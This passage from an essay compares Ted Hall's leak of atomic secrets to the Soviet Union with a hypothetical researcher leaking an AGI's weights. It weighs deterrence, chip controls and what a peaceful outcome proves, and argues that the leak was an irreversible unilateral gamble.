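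The wider charge that the spies strengthened a tyranny is hard to deny, and Hall conceded much of it in his admission about the Soviet state. They gave a dictator a powerful weapon sooner than he would otherwise have had it. But the extra power was limited, because Stalin had already installed communist governments across Eastern Europe while only the Americans had the bomb. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, found that the American monopoly did little for him in negotiations with the Soviets. The monopoly was less useful for dominating other countries than Hall had feared.

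Hall's leak could not deter an American attack while the Americans knew nothing about it, though his admirers say it prevented a war. One American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible information about Soviet progress might have prompted a preventive strike, so the leak might have led to war if the Americans had discovered in 1947 how much the spies had revealed.

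The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2023) criticizes Hall for relying on deterrence, whereas Oppenheimer and others tried to avoid an arms race altogether. The first Soviet test spurred the Americans to develop the hydrogen bomb, and the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. There would probably have been an arms race anyway, but the spies started it sooner.

### How far an AGI resembles the bomb

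Hall and Fuchs gave their information to one government, which could be deterred because it had cities to lose. Someone who publishes an AGI's weights also gives them to people who are harder to deter, since they have no cities to protect and may hide who they are. If Hall had given every extremist group a working bomb, hardly anyone would now credit him with keeping the peace. Publication would at least avoid favoring a single dictator, but it would help every dictator with enough chips to run the model.

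A leak of weights would also give away much more of the finished product than the physicists did. The Soviet Union still had to mine uranium and build reactors, factories and the bomb itself, whereas a rival state with an AGI's weights would need only computers. This would shorten the period in which the original holder might attack before its rival was ready, but also leave less time for negotiation.

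The Acheson-Lilienthal plan was conceivable because fissile material was scarce. Its agency would control the bomb by owning all of that material. An agency could try to control advanced chips the same way, but businesses around the world use chips for ordinary work, so the controls would disrupt many more people. The agency also could not count copies of an AGI's weights as it could weigh uranium. The plan also relied on treating reactor fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which turned out to be impossible. A proposal to publish an AGI after removing its dangerous abilities would likewise depend on a technical safeguard that might not work.

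Nuclear deterrence works even between countries with unequal arsenals, because a country that can already destroy its attacker's cities gains little from having more bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which more capable AI stops giving an advantage. So if the original holder still had five times as many copies, a leak might give a rival an AGI without giving it any security.

Other differences make the researcher's case for a leak stronger than Hall's. A bomb can't replace officials and police, so the American monopoly gave Truman much less lasting power than an AGI could give its holder. The bomb was also of little use in peacetime. In 1946 many people hoped for cheap electricity and new medicines from atomic energy, but its economic value was still unclear, so a farmer in another country lost very little from the monopoly. An AGI monopoly might deprive her of a cure for her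 child's illness, though she could have the cure without the weights, just as countries could have had reactor fuel without bombs under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

### What a good outcome would prove

The superpowers never fought a nuclear war, which leads some people to think that Hall was right. But the absence of a war is weak evidence, because there might have been no war without him either. Suppose a historian thinks it equally likely that the spies cut the chance of a nuclear war from 20 percent to 10, or that they raised it from 20 percent to 30. Peace was then 90 percent likely if they helped and 70 percent likely if they did harm. Knowing that peace lasted should raise her confidence that they helped from 50 percent to only 56. (The figures are invented.)

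A good outcome disproves the claim that a leak was bound to end in disaster. It doesn't show that the risk was worth taking, any more than a drunk driver's safe arrival shows that he was fit to drive. A bad outcome wouldn't prove that Hall chose badly either. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the whole period is a single observation, and they argue that we can learn more from how people made decisions than from how things turned out.

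In late 1944 Hall knew that the United States was building a terrible weapon and excluding the Soviet Union, its ally. He did not know whether the bomb would work, whether the Americans would offer to share control after the war, or that Fuchs was already helping Moscow. An insider is subject to the unilateralist's curse and may also take a risk to do something another has already done. Hall also misjudged the Soviet government, and his plan for making the world safer depended most on being right about it.

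Bohr couldn't foresee the next five years any better than Hall could. But when Churchill rejected his proposal, Bohr had not given anyone a weapon, and he could make his case again. Hall could not take back the secrets he had given the Soviet state, even if he changed his mind about it.
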